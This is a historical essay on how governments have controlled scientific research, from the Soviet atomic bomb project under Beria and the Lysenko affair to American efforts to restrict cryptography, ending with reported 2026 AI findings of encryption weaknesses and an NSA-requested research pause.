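Congress's *Public Law 703* (1954) provided for hearings and judicial review on licences, so outsiders could challenge a reactor. The law changed much less about weapons. The government kept its monopoly on bombs and still owned all fissionable material, even when a company was using it. Congress's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* show that the born-secret rule survived, though the law now also gave "public understanding" as a reason to release information. Companies could apply for access to secret reactor data if their staff passed security checks.

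### How atomic research fared on the four tests

By the end of 1954, atomic weapons research had plainly failed the test of secrecy, because secrecy law covered even ideas a private citizen might have without government help, and voters could not read the strongest argument against the largest weapon their country had ever built.

On weapons, it also failed the test of whether anyone could reverse a decision. Every adviser on the committee had opposed the hydrogen bomb and been overruled, and the best known of them then lost his clearance. Courts stayed out of both matters. The Joint Committee was the only check with a legal right to see the secrets, and it used its knowledge mostly to demand more bombs. The Senate's revolt over patents shows that Congress could still fight hard over nuclear power, but on that subject companies, local governments and voters had something to gain and enough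 information to argue.

The government controlled atomic research only partly by command. It took fissionable material out of private ownership, which it did with almost nothing else in peacetime. But it hired its contractors and scientists, and none of them had to work on the bomb.

Civilians had the final say over atomic research, so it passed the remaining test, though not comfortably. Presidents decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb and kept the right to decide whether to use it, and no general overruled them. But McMahon, Strauss and Borden, who were among those who pushed hardest for more weapons and tighter security, were all civilians. Lasswell wrote little about such people in his 1941 article. They look much more like the civilians with a military outlook whom he described in 1962. The law reserved the commission's seats for civilians, which could not keep such people out.

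## How the Soviet state commanded its scientists

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin settled how the Soviet Union would control atomic energy work by signing a secret decree, without parliamentary debate. The young American physicists who fought their army's atomic energy bill that October had no counterparts in Moscow. Soviet security officials faced almost none of the checks that slowed General Groves, so their record is a good test of what a state can get from its scientists by command.

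### Beria's committee

The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), a small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, issued a decree putting all atomic work under a nine-man Special Committee. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police for most of the war. The other members were party leaders, industrial managers, one of Beria's police deputies and two physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. A technical council with a majority of scientists examined research plans before they reached the committee. The First Chief Directorate, under the former munitions minister Boris Vannikov, managed the laboratories, mines and factories.

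The committee had its own staff and bank account, and officials entered the project's costs in the state budget only as "Special Expenditures". Beria also took charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. Nobody outside the project, not even a minister, could ask the directorate about its work without special permission. In Washington, Congress's Joint Committee would soon have a legal right to information about the American program.

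The Soviet atomic bomb project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, according to the historian David Holloway, who interviewed several of its leading scientists (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 200,000 more worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the plants that made bomb material and similar places. Stalin had told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had just devastated the country.

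Each nuclear plant had an official called "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and watched the staff. One told Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, how many letters he had received denouncing Khariton, and added that he didn't believe any of them. Beria kept Khariton because he was useful, even though Khariton was Jewish, had studied in Cambridge and had a mother living in Jerusalem, any of which could have ended his career elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

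### Prison bureaus and closed cities

The police had run laboratories for years before the bomb. In the early 1930s they locked up about nineteen experts on plague and other diseases in a former convent and made them work on biological weapons. In 1938 Beria created a department to manage prison design bureaus, where engineers convicted of invented crimes designed aircraft and engines. Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, who later led the Soviet rocket programme, worked in such bureaus as prisoners and were freed in 1944.

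Most of these prisoners were victims of political purges whom the police later put to work, but sometimes the police seem to have chosen people for their skills. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) cites research by the historian Asif Siddiqi showing that the police targeted members of "useful" professions, such as geologists, whom they "recruited" for mining by arresting them. Officials believed that forced labour cost almost nothing. The Soviet state thus commanded specialists by imprisoning them, and the American programme did nothing similar.

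Free scientists on the bomb project lived in closed cities, which the government left off maps. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that these towns took over features of the prison camp system. The residents were also privileged. Geographical, a British magazine, reports that Ozersk, the town beside the Mayak plutonium plant, avoided the worst food shortages and had better housing than most Soviet towns. But its residents lived with radiation, and in 1957 the plant had one of the world's worst nuclear accidents.

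*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes how secrecy also created a "parasitic bureaucracy" of offices and paperwork whose only purpose was to serve the secrecy rules. These offices had an interest in keeping the rules whether or not a foreign enemy would have learned anything from the files.

### What scientists could refuse

Beria rewarded success lavishly. The government had already made scientists a privileged group. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, dates the change to a March 1946 decree that raised research spending and scientists' salaries. The punishment for failure was less clear. The scientists told a story that Beria had listed the sentences he would impose if the first bomb did not explode, and that after the successful test in August 1949 he gave a medal to each man he had planned to shoot. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks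 the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

Some people refused to join. Andrei Sakharov, then a young theoretical physicist, turned down the atomic project more than once before his institute assigned him to a group studying the hydrogen bomb. According to the website sakharov.space, he could not refuse when Beria personally offered him a transfer to the weapons laboratory in 1949. Kapitsa managed to leave the Special Committee. In late 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Kapitsa lost all his official posts in 1946 but stayed out of prison, and much the same happened to Oppenheimer eight years later.

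Scientists who stayed had influence over technical questions and could sometimes protect each other. When party inspectors wanted to punish Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory who had openly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria let him stay. In March 1954 Kurchatov and several colleagues warned the country's leaders in a secret memorandum that a nuclear war could end all life on earth.

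The scientists had no say in how the state would use the weapons they built. After the hydrogen bomb test of November 1955, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would never explode over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. In memoirs quoted on sakharov.space, Sakharov wrote that he concluded people at the top of "the Party and military hierarchy would make the decisions".

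### Why genetics fell and physics survived

The security services treated some sciences differently from others, which suggests they wanted more than obedience. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics and promised larger harvests, won official backing for his theory of heredity. Research institutes dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories, and Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964. Critics had also long accused relativity and quantum mechanics of "idealism", or treating the world as dependent on the mind. Physicists expected similar treatment in March 1949, when officials planned a national conference to expose idealism in their field, but the conference never took place.

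Lysenko had nearly lost. According to Kojevnikov, the party's propaganda department had invited scholars in 1948 to criticize each other in "creative disputes", and geneticists used the invitation to attack him. In April, Yuri Zhdanov, the young official who supervised science for the party, publicly sided with them. Lysenko complained about Zhdanov to Stalin, who supported Lysenko and personally edited his speech, cutting back its talk of class struggle. Lysenko prepared the August meeting in secret, so most of his opponents were absent. The meeting copied the form of a party congress, after which nobody could reopen the argument.

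The physics conference began with a quarrel between institutions. Professors at Moscow University resented the physicists of the Academy of Sciences, who controlled the journals and most of the privileges. After Lysenko's victory they saw a chance to attack. Their organizing committee met for three months and drafted a resolution accusing leading physicists of idealism and of bowing to the West. This happened during a wider campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of whom were Jewish. The resolution also asked for more graduate students and research money for the universities. In *Soviet Physicists during the War*, Ichikawa likewise finds material rivalries and personal resentments from the war behind the ideological language.

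According to the best-known account of what happened next, the bomb saved physics. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book of that name, repeats the story that Stalin called off the conference and told Beria to leave the physicists in peace. In Holloway's book, Stalin adds that they can always shoot the physicists later. In another version, Beria asked Kurchatov whether to purge relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) defends the general idea, arguing that physicists deliberately used their weapons work as a "nuclear shield" against ideological attack.

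Kojevnikov found no document to support the story. Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb in March 1949, and Soviet officials could not admit, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. The papers Kojevnikov found suggest an intrigue in the party's offices. After the conference date passed, the education minister proposed a new one. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of propaganda, then recommended a delay without naming a date. The party's Secretariat approved his wording on 9 April, apparently with little discussion, which ended plans for the conference. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Academy, had signed the earlier proposals but not the last one, and he was apparently at the meeting.

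A missing document is only mild evidence against the bomb story, because Beria could have settled the matter by telephone. The Wilson Center notes that the Special Committee's files stayed practically closed to researchers for more than 40 years. The timing is harder to explain, because Beria had three months to stop the preparations if he thought the conference endangered the bomb. A weaker version, that the project protected the people who worked on it, is more plausible. Kojevnikov himself reports that the accusations never touched them, and Altshuler's case fits that pattern.

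A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books instead credits the physicists' courage and the absence of anyone like Lysenko among them. But the geneticists had been brave too. Sergei Vavilov's brother Nikolai, the country's most famous geneticist, starved to death in prison in 1943.

Military value cannot explain every case, because linguistics had none and did well. In June 1950 Stalin intervened in a dispute among linguists and supported traditional international scholarship against a home-grown revolutionary theory much like Lysenko's. Together with the August meeting, this suggests that much depended on who reached Stalin and when, and that a science without military value had no protection if he chose badly.

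### The attack on cybernetics

From 1950 Soviet writers also denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded the field in 1948. A Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1954 called it a reactionary pseudoscience. In this case, the historian Slava Gerovitch finds no order from the top in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002). Journalists and philosophers needed American targets for their propaganda, and they copied their criticisms from each other, often without reading Wiener.

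Meanwhile the armed forces wanted computers, and engineers were building them for weapons calculations. The critics mostly attacked the idea that machines could think, not the machines themselves, so the state could publicly condemn a theory while secretly funding its applications.

Men with military connections then rescued the theory. Anatoly Kitov, an army officer, read Wiener's book in a secret library. In 1955 he and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov published a defence of cybernetics in the country's main philosophical journal. Sobolev had worked on the atomic project. In 1959 the Academy created a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral, and two years later the party praised the field in its new programme. Some geneticists published their work as cybernetics while Lysenko was still powerful. The military gave scientists a way around the censors, but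 only because the subject was useful for weapons.

### Defence first, civilian computers later

In December 1957 the government created a military-industrial commission to coordinate the ministries that made weapons. Its first chairman, Dmitry Ustinov, had run the arms industry during the war. The commission assigned each ministry its tasks and deadlines. Defence factories got the best materials and people, leaving the rest to civilian industry. Military inspectors in these factories could reject bad work, a power that ordinary Soviet customers lacked. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) reports that by 1990 the industrial ministries received 87 per cent of the research and development budget, mostly for military purposes.

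In 1959 Kitov proposed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that civilian planners use the armed forces' computers when the military did not need them. The Defence Ministry rejected the plan, and Kitov lost his party membership and his post. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, spent much of the next two decades promoting a national computer network to manage the economy. In 1970 the country's leaders approved only a reduced version, after the finance minister objected. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames competition among ministries that each wanted to control their own machines and data. In the United States, the Defense Department funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and researchers who cooperated fairly freely connected its first computers in 1969.

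Commanding an industry therefore did not make its parts work together. Each Soviet ministry ran its own small command system, and nobody above the ministries cared enough about computing to force them to share.

### Whether command wins races

The atomic bomb is the best evidence that commanding scientists works. The Soviet Union tested one only four years after Hiroshima, despite starting with almost no uranium. Stalin thought this was slow because Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The bomb was also a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described in detail. Khariton and Kurchatov chose that design because they were in a hurry. The United States had built the original through a secret project run by the army, so comparing the two projects gives only weak evidence about whether command works better than a freer system.

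Copying and secrecy had drawbacks. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, and many believed that another secret group was working on the same problem. Hargittai, a historian of science, describes their frustration at being given set tasks that left no room for their own ideas. Their talent became more visible in the hydrogen bomb project, for which there was less stolen information. Beria gave the available intelligence to one group but withheld it from Sakharov's group, which produced the first design that worked, in August 1953.

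The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in 1961. Orders from above explain only part of this success. According to a review by Humanities Underground (2011), Siddiqi's book *The Red Rockets' Glare* traces the satellite's origins to informal groups of space enthusiasts that formed before the revolution. Korolev used a missile programme to pursue his own goal of spaceflight, which the government had not assigned him.

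The Soviet Union, however, lost the race to the moon. Korolev and Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, fell out over which fuel to use in the N-1 moon rocket and eventually stopped speaking, so Korolev had to build it without Glushko. Every test launch failed, and officials hid the programme so well that most Soviet citizens first heard of it in 1989. The American programme was arguably more centralized. NASA, a civilian agency working in public, chose one plan and paid contractors to carry it out, while Soviet leaders let rival designers compete for overlapping projects.

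Soviet computing shows the limits of copying. In the late 1960s the government decided to imitate IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s and were already out of date, because IBM was selling their successors. Delay had mattered less for the atomic bomb, since a copy of a 1945 design was still an effective weapon in 1949. Command worked best when the goal was clear, somebody else had shown that it was possible, and the country's leader paid constant attention. A state project in frontier AI would have that attention for as long as politicians stayed worried, but its goal would keep changing.

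### Whether rivals grow alike

Some people feared that competition would make the two superpowers resemble each other, and others, including Sakharov, hoped it would. In an essay he sent abroad in 1968, he argued that the capitalist and socialist systems should converge. The government then removed him from secret work.

The two countries did grow alike in weapons, mostly because the Soviet side imitated the American one in an arms race that Holloway calls strongly "mimetic". Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until after Truman announced the American programme. He then asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed within a month. Eight American advisers had argued against the weapon, but Holloway finds no sign of moral objections among the Soviet scientists until after the test of 1955. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built up its missiles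 to match American numbers, because its leaders thought Washington would not otherwise treat them as equals.

American leaders reacted to Soviet successes too. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, they created NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Congress paid for science and language teaching. They sometimes reacted to expected successes that never came. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned that Soviet investment in cybernetics could give Moscow a tremendous advantage by 1970.

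American and Soviet methods converged much less than the two countries' weapons did. Both countries wanted the German engineers who had built the V-2 missile. The United States offered them contracts, while Stalin signed a secret order in May 1946 to move the experts in the Soviet zone to Russia, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The introduction to *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of the Soviet rocket engineer Chertok, describes the two countries' rocket projects as "independent but parallel". The United States had secret towns, loyalty checks and the born-secret rule, but it did not copy the Soviet prison laboratories, official rulings on scientific theories or planning agency for the whole economy. It began most of its secrecy measures during or just after the Second World War, before Americans knew much about the Soviet ones.

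Competition could also produce openness, because both sides wanted prestige and had to show their results to get it. In 1955 the Soviet government sent a large delegation of previously secret nuclear researchers to a conference in Geneva, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov describe in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. The next year Kurchatov lectured in Britain on Soviet research into controlled fusion, a subject that Western governments still classified.

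### Party rule before the Cold War

Much of the Soviet state's power over scientists came from the Communist Party's monopoly on politics, which was older than the rivalry with the United States. The first big show trial of engineers took place in 1928, after police arrested 53 people from the coal industry and accused them of sabotage. Five were shot (Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*). In November 1937 the police executed Lev Shubnikov, a 36-year-old physicist, on false charges of treason (Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist*). By the time Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, no independent court, newspaper or rival party remained to resist him. The Soviet record is therefore poor evidence that foreign danger can remove such institutions from a country that still has them.

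Stalin used foreign danger as a justification, and the engineers' accusers claimed the engineers were working for enemies abroad. But in the late 1940s he did not expect war soon. Holloway thinks he was preparing for a war that might come in 20 or 30 years, and that he wanted the bomb partly to stop the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to intimidate him.

Lasswell's 1941 article distinguished the garrison state from a state run by party officials, and events after Stalin's death in March 1953 support the distinction. The other party leaders had army officers arrest Beria in June and had him shot in December. They abolished the Special Committee and gave the nuclear industry to an ordinary, though secret, ministry. The prison design bureaus also closed. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb without Beria in August 1953, and the arms race continued for more than thirty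 years.

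## Whether a government can make a field of research secret

Soviet officials could make a whole field secret because the state employed everyone who worked in it. American officials have tried to control researchers they did not employ, most persistently in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency always led by military officers, intercepts foreign messages and protects the government's own. A conference talk published by Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, says the government effectively monopolized cryptography in the decades before the 1970s, starving academic research. Since then the NSA has tried to control the field through patent law, persuasion, research grants, technical standards and export rules. In the autumn of 2026 it reportedly asked three AI companies to stop working on code-breaking.

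### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications and have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on any whose publication they consider "detrimental to national security". The inventor then gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An inventor who reveals the invention anyway can go to prison for two years. The Federation notes that the government can impose these orders even on private inventions that it neither owns nor controls.

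At the end of the 2024 financial year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. The navy and air force requested most of the new orders, and the NSA requested only two. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, but 39 of the 132 new orders in the 2017 financial year were "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). In a note on the 2007 figures, the Federation observed that nobody had ever successfully challenged such orders in court, although they appear to restrict private speech.

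The Act covers only people who apply for a patent. A mathematician who finds a faster way to break a code can publish it, and a company can keep such a method as a trade secret without involving the Patent Office.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons covers information from the moment anyone produces it, so it has no such gap. Its one serious test against the press came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from published material, tours of weapons plants and interviews. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show how little the secrecy protected. The Energy Department saw a draft and said it contained restricted data.

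On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren forbade publication until he could hold a full trial. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would harm free speech, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Much of the evidence was secret, so the editors could not read parts of the case against them.

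The government's position weakened over the summer, when a researcher working for the defence found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified the report by mistake and put it there. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter describing a similar design. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

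Both sides could therefore claim a success. The government had kept an article out of print for six months, and no higher court has ever decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's ideas secret. But the injunction became useless as soon as one other person, Hansen, published, and he had no more access to secrets than Morland did.

### The Stanford papers

Congress has never passed a born-secret law for cryptography. This mattered in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The two start with two public numbers, *g* and a large prime *p*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g* to the power *a* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the remainder they received to their own secret power and takes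 the remainder on dividing by *p* again. Both get the same key, because the order in which *a* and *b* are applied doesn't change the result. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from a remainder to *a* or *b*, which is extremely slow for well-chosen large numbers.

Most encryption on the internet still relies on calculations of this kind, which are easy to do but hard to reverse. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that nobody has proved they must be hard to reverse.

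According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency admitted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". Mathematicians at GCHQ, its British counterpart, had found the same methods between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. The secrecy gained the agencies only a few years before outsiders discovered the methods independently.

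In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers. He warned that articles on codes fell under the rules for exporting weapons, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own behalf.

Hellman and two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at Cornell University that October. Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, concluded that neither classification rules nor the Atomic Energy Act applied to unclassified research on codes. The arms export law might apply if a judge counted a lecture as an export, but a prosecution under it might not survive a First Amendment challenge.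 Schwartz told Hellman that Stanford would defend him, but that he could still be jailed if convicted. The students' families worried about the risk, so Hellman gave the talks on 10 October while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him. None of them was prosecuted.

The government's lawyers soon agreed with much of Schwartz's reasoning. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the arms export rules to license academic papers on cryptography would be unconstitutional.

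### From secrecy orders to voluntary review

The NSA had meanwhile turned to the Invention Secrecy Act. In April 1978, at the agency's request, the Patent Office issued two orders barring patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device with a federal research grant. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Neither man kept quiet. Davida's university protested, and Nicolai went to the newspapers. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

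Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director in the week of Meyer's letter, went to California to ask the researchers what they wanted. They told him that businesses would soon need codes for their computers and that the government would not supply them. Inman still feared that foreign governments would adopt the new methods. He first had a bill drafted, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the internal history that Stanford Magazine quotes, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

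In January 1979 Inman appealed to researchers in public, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. He argued that open publication could do real damage and asked for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of academics and NSA officials, which recommended in 1981 that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them. Authors could refuse to send their papers or ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement lasted about a decade and, Inman recalled, broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

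The NSA had more success with money and technical standards. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation for grants related to its work, and approved one from Ron Rivest of MIT because the wording was too general for the reviewers to see what he might do. Rivest used the money to help invent RSA, for many years the most widely used system of public-key encryption. When his colleague Leonard Adleman applied in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his results, so he insisted on civilian money and got it.

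In the 1970s the NSA had also pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, the official code for American banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so searching through all of them became 256 times quicker. Inman told an audience in 1979 that claims of NSA tampering were "totally false". He has since acknowledged that the agency wanted a code strong enough to stop a business competitor but not a government determined to break it. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

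### Open research becomes official policy

By the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science in general. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, was already studying the problem and published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a month later. After secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal from American technology, but very little of it through universities. The panel thought the United States would stay ahead by working faster, which required open discussion.

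The panel accepted limits on university research in the few cases that met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use. It had to have a direct military application or involve production methods with both military and civilian uses. Sharing it had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States had to be the only source, unless friendly countries that had the technology protected it equally well.

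President Reagan adopted the general idea on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive said that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Officials who needed to control federally funded research had to classify it, and they could restrict unclassified results only if a law allowed it. This stopped agencies from creating a vague category of research that was neither classified nor free to publish.

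The directive defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excluded research that companies keep to themselves. It therefore offers little protection to researchers working on cryptography inside AI companies today.

### Clipper, Bernstein and export rules

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach and offered people strong encryption that the police could open. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the part of the signal that gave investigators access and still use the encryption. The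 administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

Export rules on encryption lasted longer. The US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s ordinary American programs sold abroad could use keys no longer than 40 bits. In 1997 a graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that computer source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. A panel of the appeals court agreed 2 to 1 in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government changed its rules to let companies export most encryption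 products after a single review, and to let people post source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

American software companies probably did more than Bernstein to cause this change. They were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger products, and members of both parties in Congress supported them. The NSA had nonetheless delayed the spread of strong encryption for about twenty years after Meyer's letter. Some of the weak export codes stayed in use long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using them.

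### What the AI companies found

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic published attacks that its Mythos model had discovered on two cryptographic algorithms, as AI Frontiers reported. Later discoveries stayed private. On 2 December the NSA and two civilian cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the three agencies as saying that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat". But a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them years later.

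The US government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, codes that use different mathematics and should resist future quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the call, Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also changing their commercial and internal models so that they would not help develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies planned to move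 their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named an affected algorithm, and outside accounts are hard to reconcile. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that someone had broken P-256, a standard that uses points on an elliptic curve for calculations like Diffie and Hellman's. It also reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, guessed at something similar from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. However, the Financial Times cited two people who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, another common standard, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble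 to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Cryptographers call a code broken when they know an attack much faster than the code was designed to allow, even if nobody yet has the computing power to carry it out. A new attack of this kind on elliptic curves would be consistent with all these reports, but no official has confirmed one.

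### The request to stop

Everything known about the NSA's request to pause research comes from unnamed people. The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, said that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Its summary did not attribute the decision to the government. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November and adds that Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

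Reuters went further on 6 December, citing two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Reuters also reported that Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, writing the same day, agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He wrote that the talks began in the summer and that one reason for them was intelligence officials' fear that China might steal the work.

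The companies have not confirmed any of this. Their joint statement does not mention a pause, and it describes testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as a current practice. Anthropic published four papers on post-quantum codes on 30 November, well after its reported pause began. It may have finished them before the pause, or the pause may cover only attacks on codes now in wide use.

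The NSA has also shown the companies proposed rules, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, though the government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science. The agency would see any significant finding first, and companies would have to limit customers' use of AI to search for weaknesses in codes. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or, as *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes, who would enforce them.

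Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, writes that the NSA has already shut down the companies' research. The Reuters report supports the weaker claim that the companies stopped when the agency asked. A company can in principle refuse a request, though it may have good reasons not to.

### Support and objections

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He treated encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. That argument would be harder to confine to encryption if AI models became equally useful for designing weapons or finding submarines.

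Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He also objects to who speaks for the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, sets US public encryption standards, but its only statement named no algorithm and appeared to discuss only Anthropic's published papers. The NSA gave more technical information, but many cryptographers distrust it. Soghoian's understanding is that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access if they speak. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST taking the lead.

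Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepts more of the government's case. She welcomes cooperation between the AI companies and security agencies, and thinks researchers should hold back dangerous details while others repair their systems (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes delaying publication from slowing research. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so if friendly experts stop trying, nobody learns which codes to replace. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a financial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to prefer this position.

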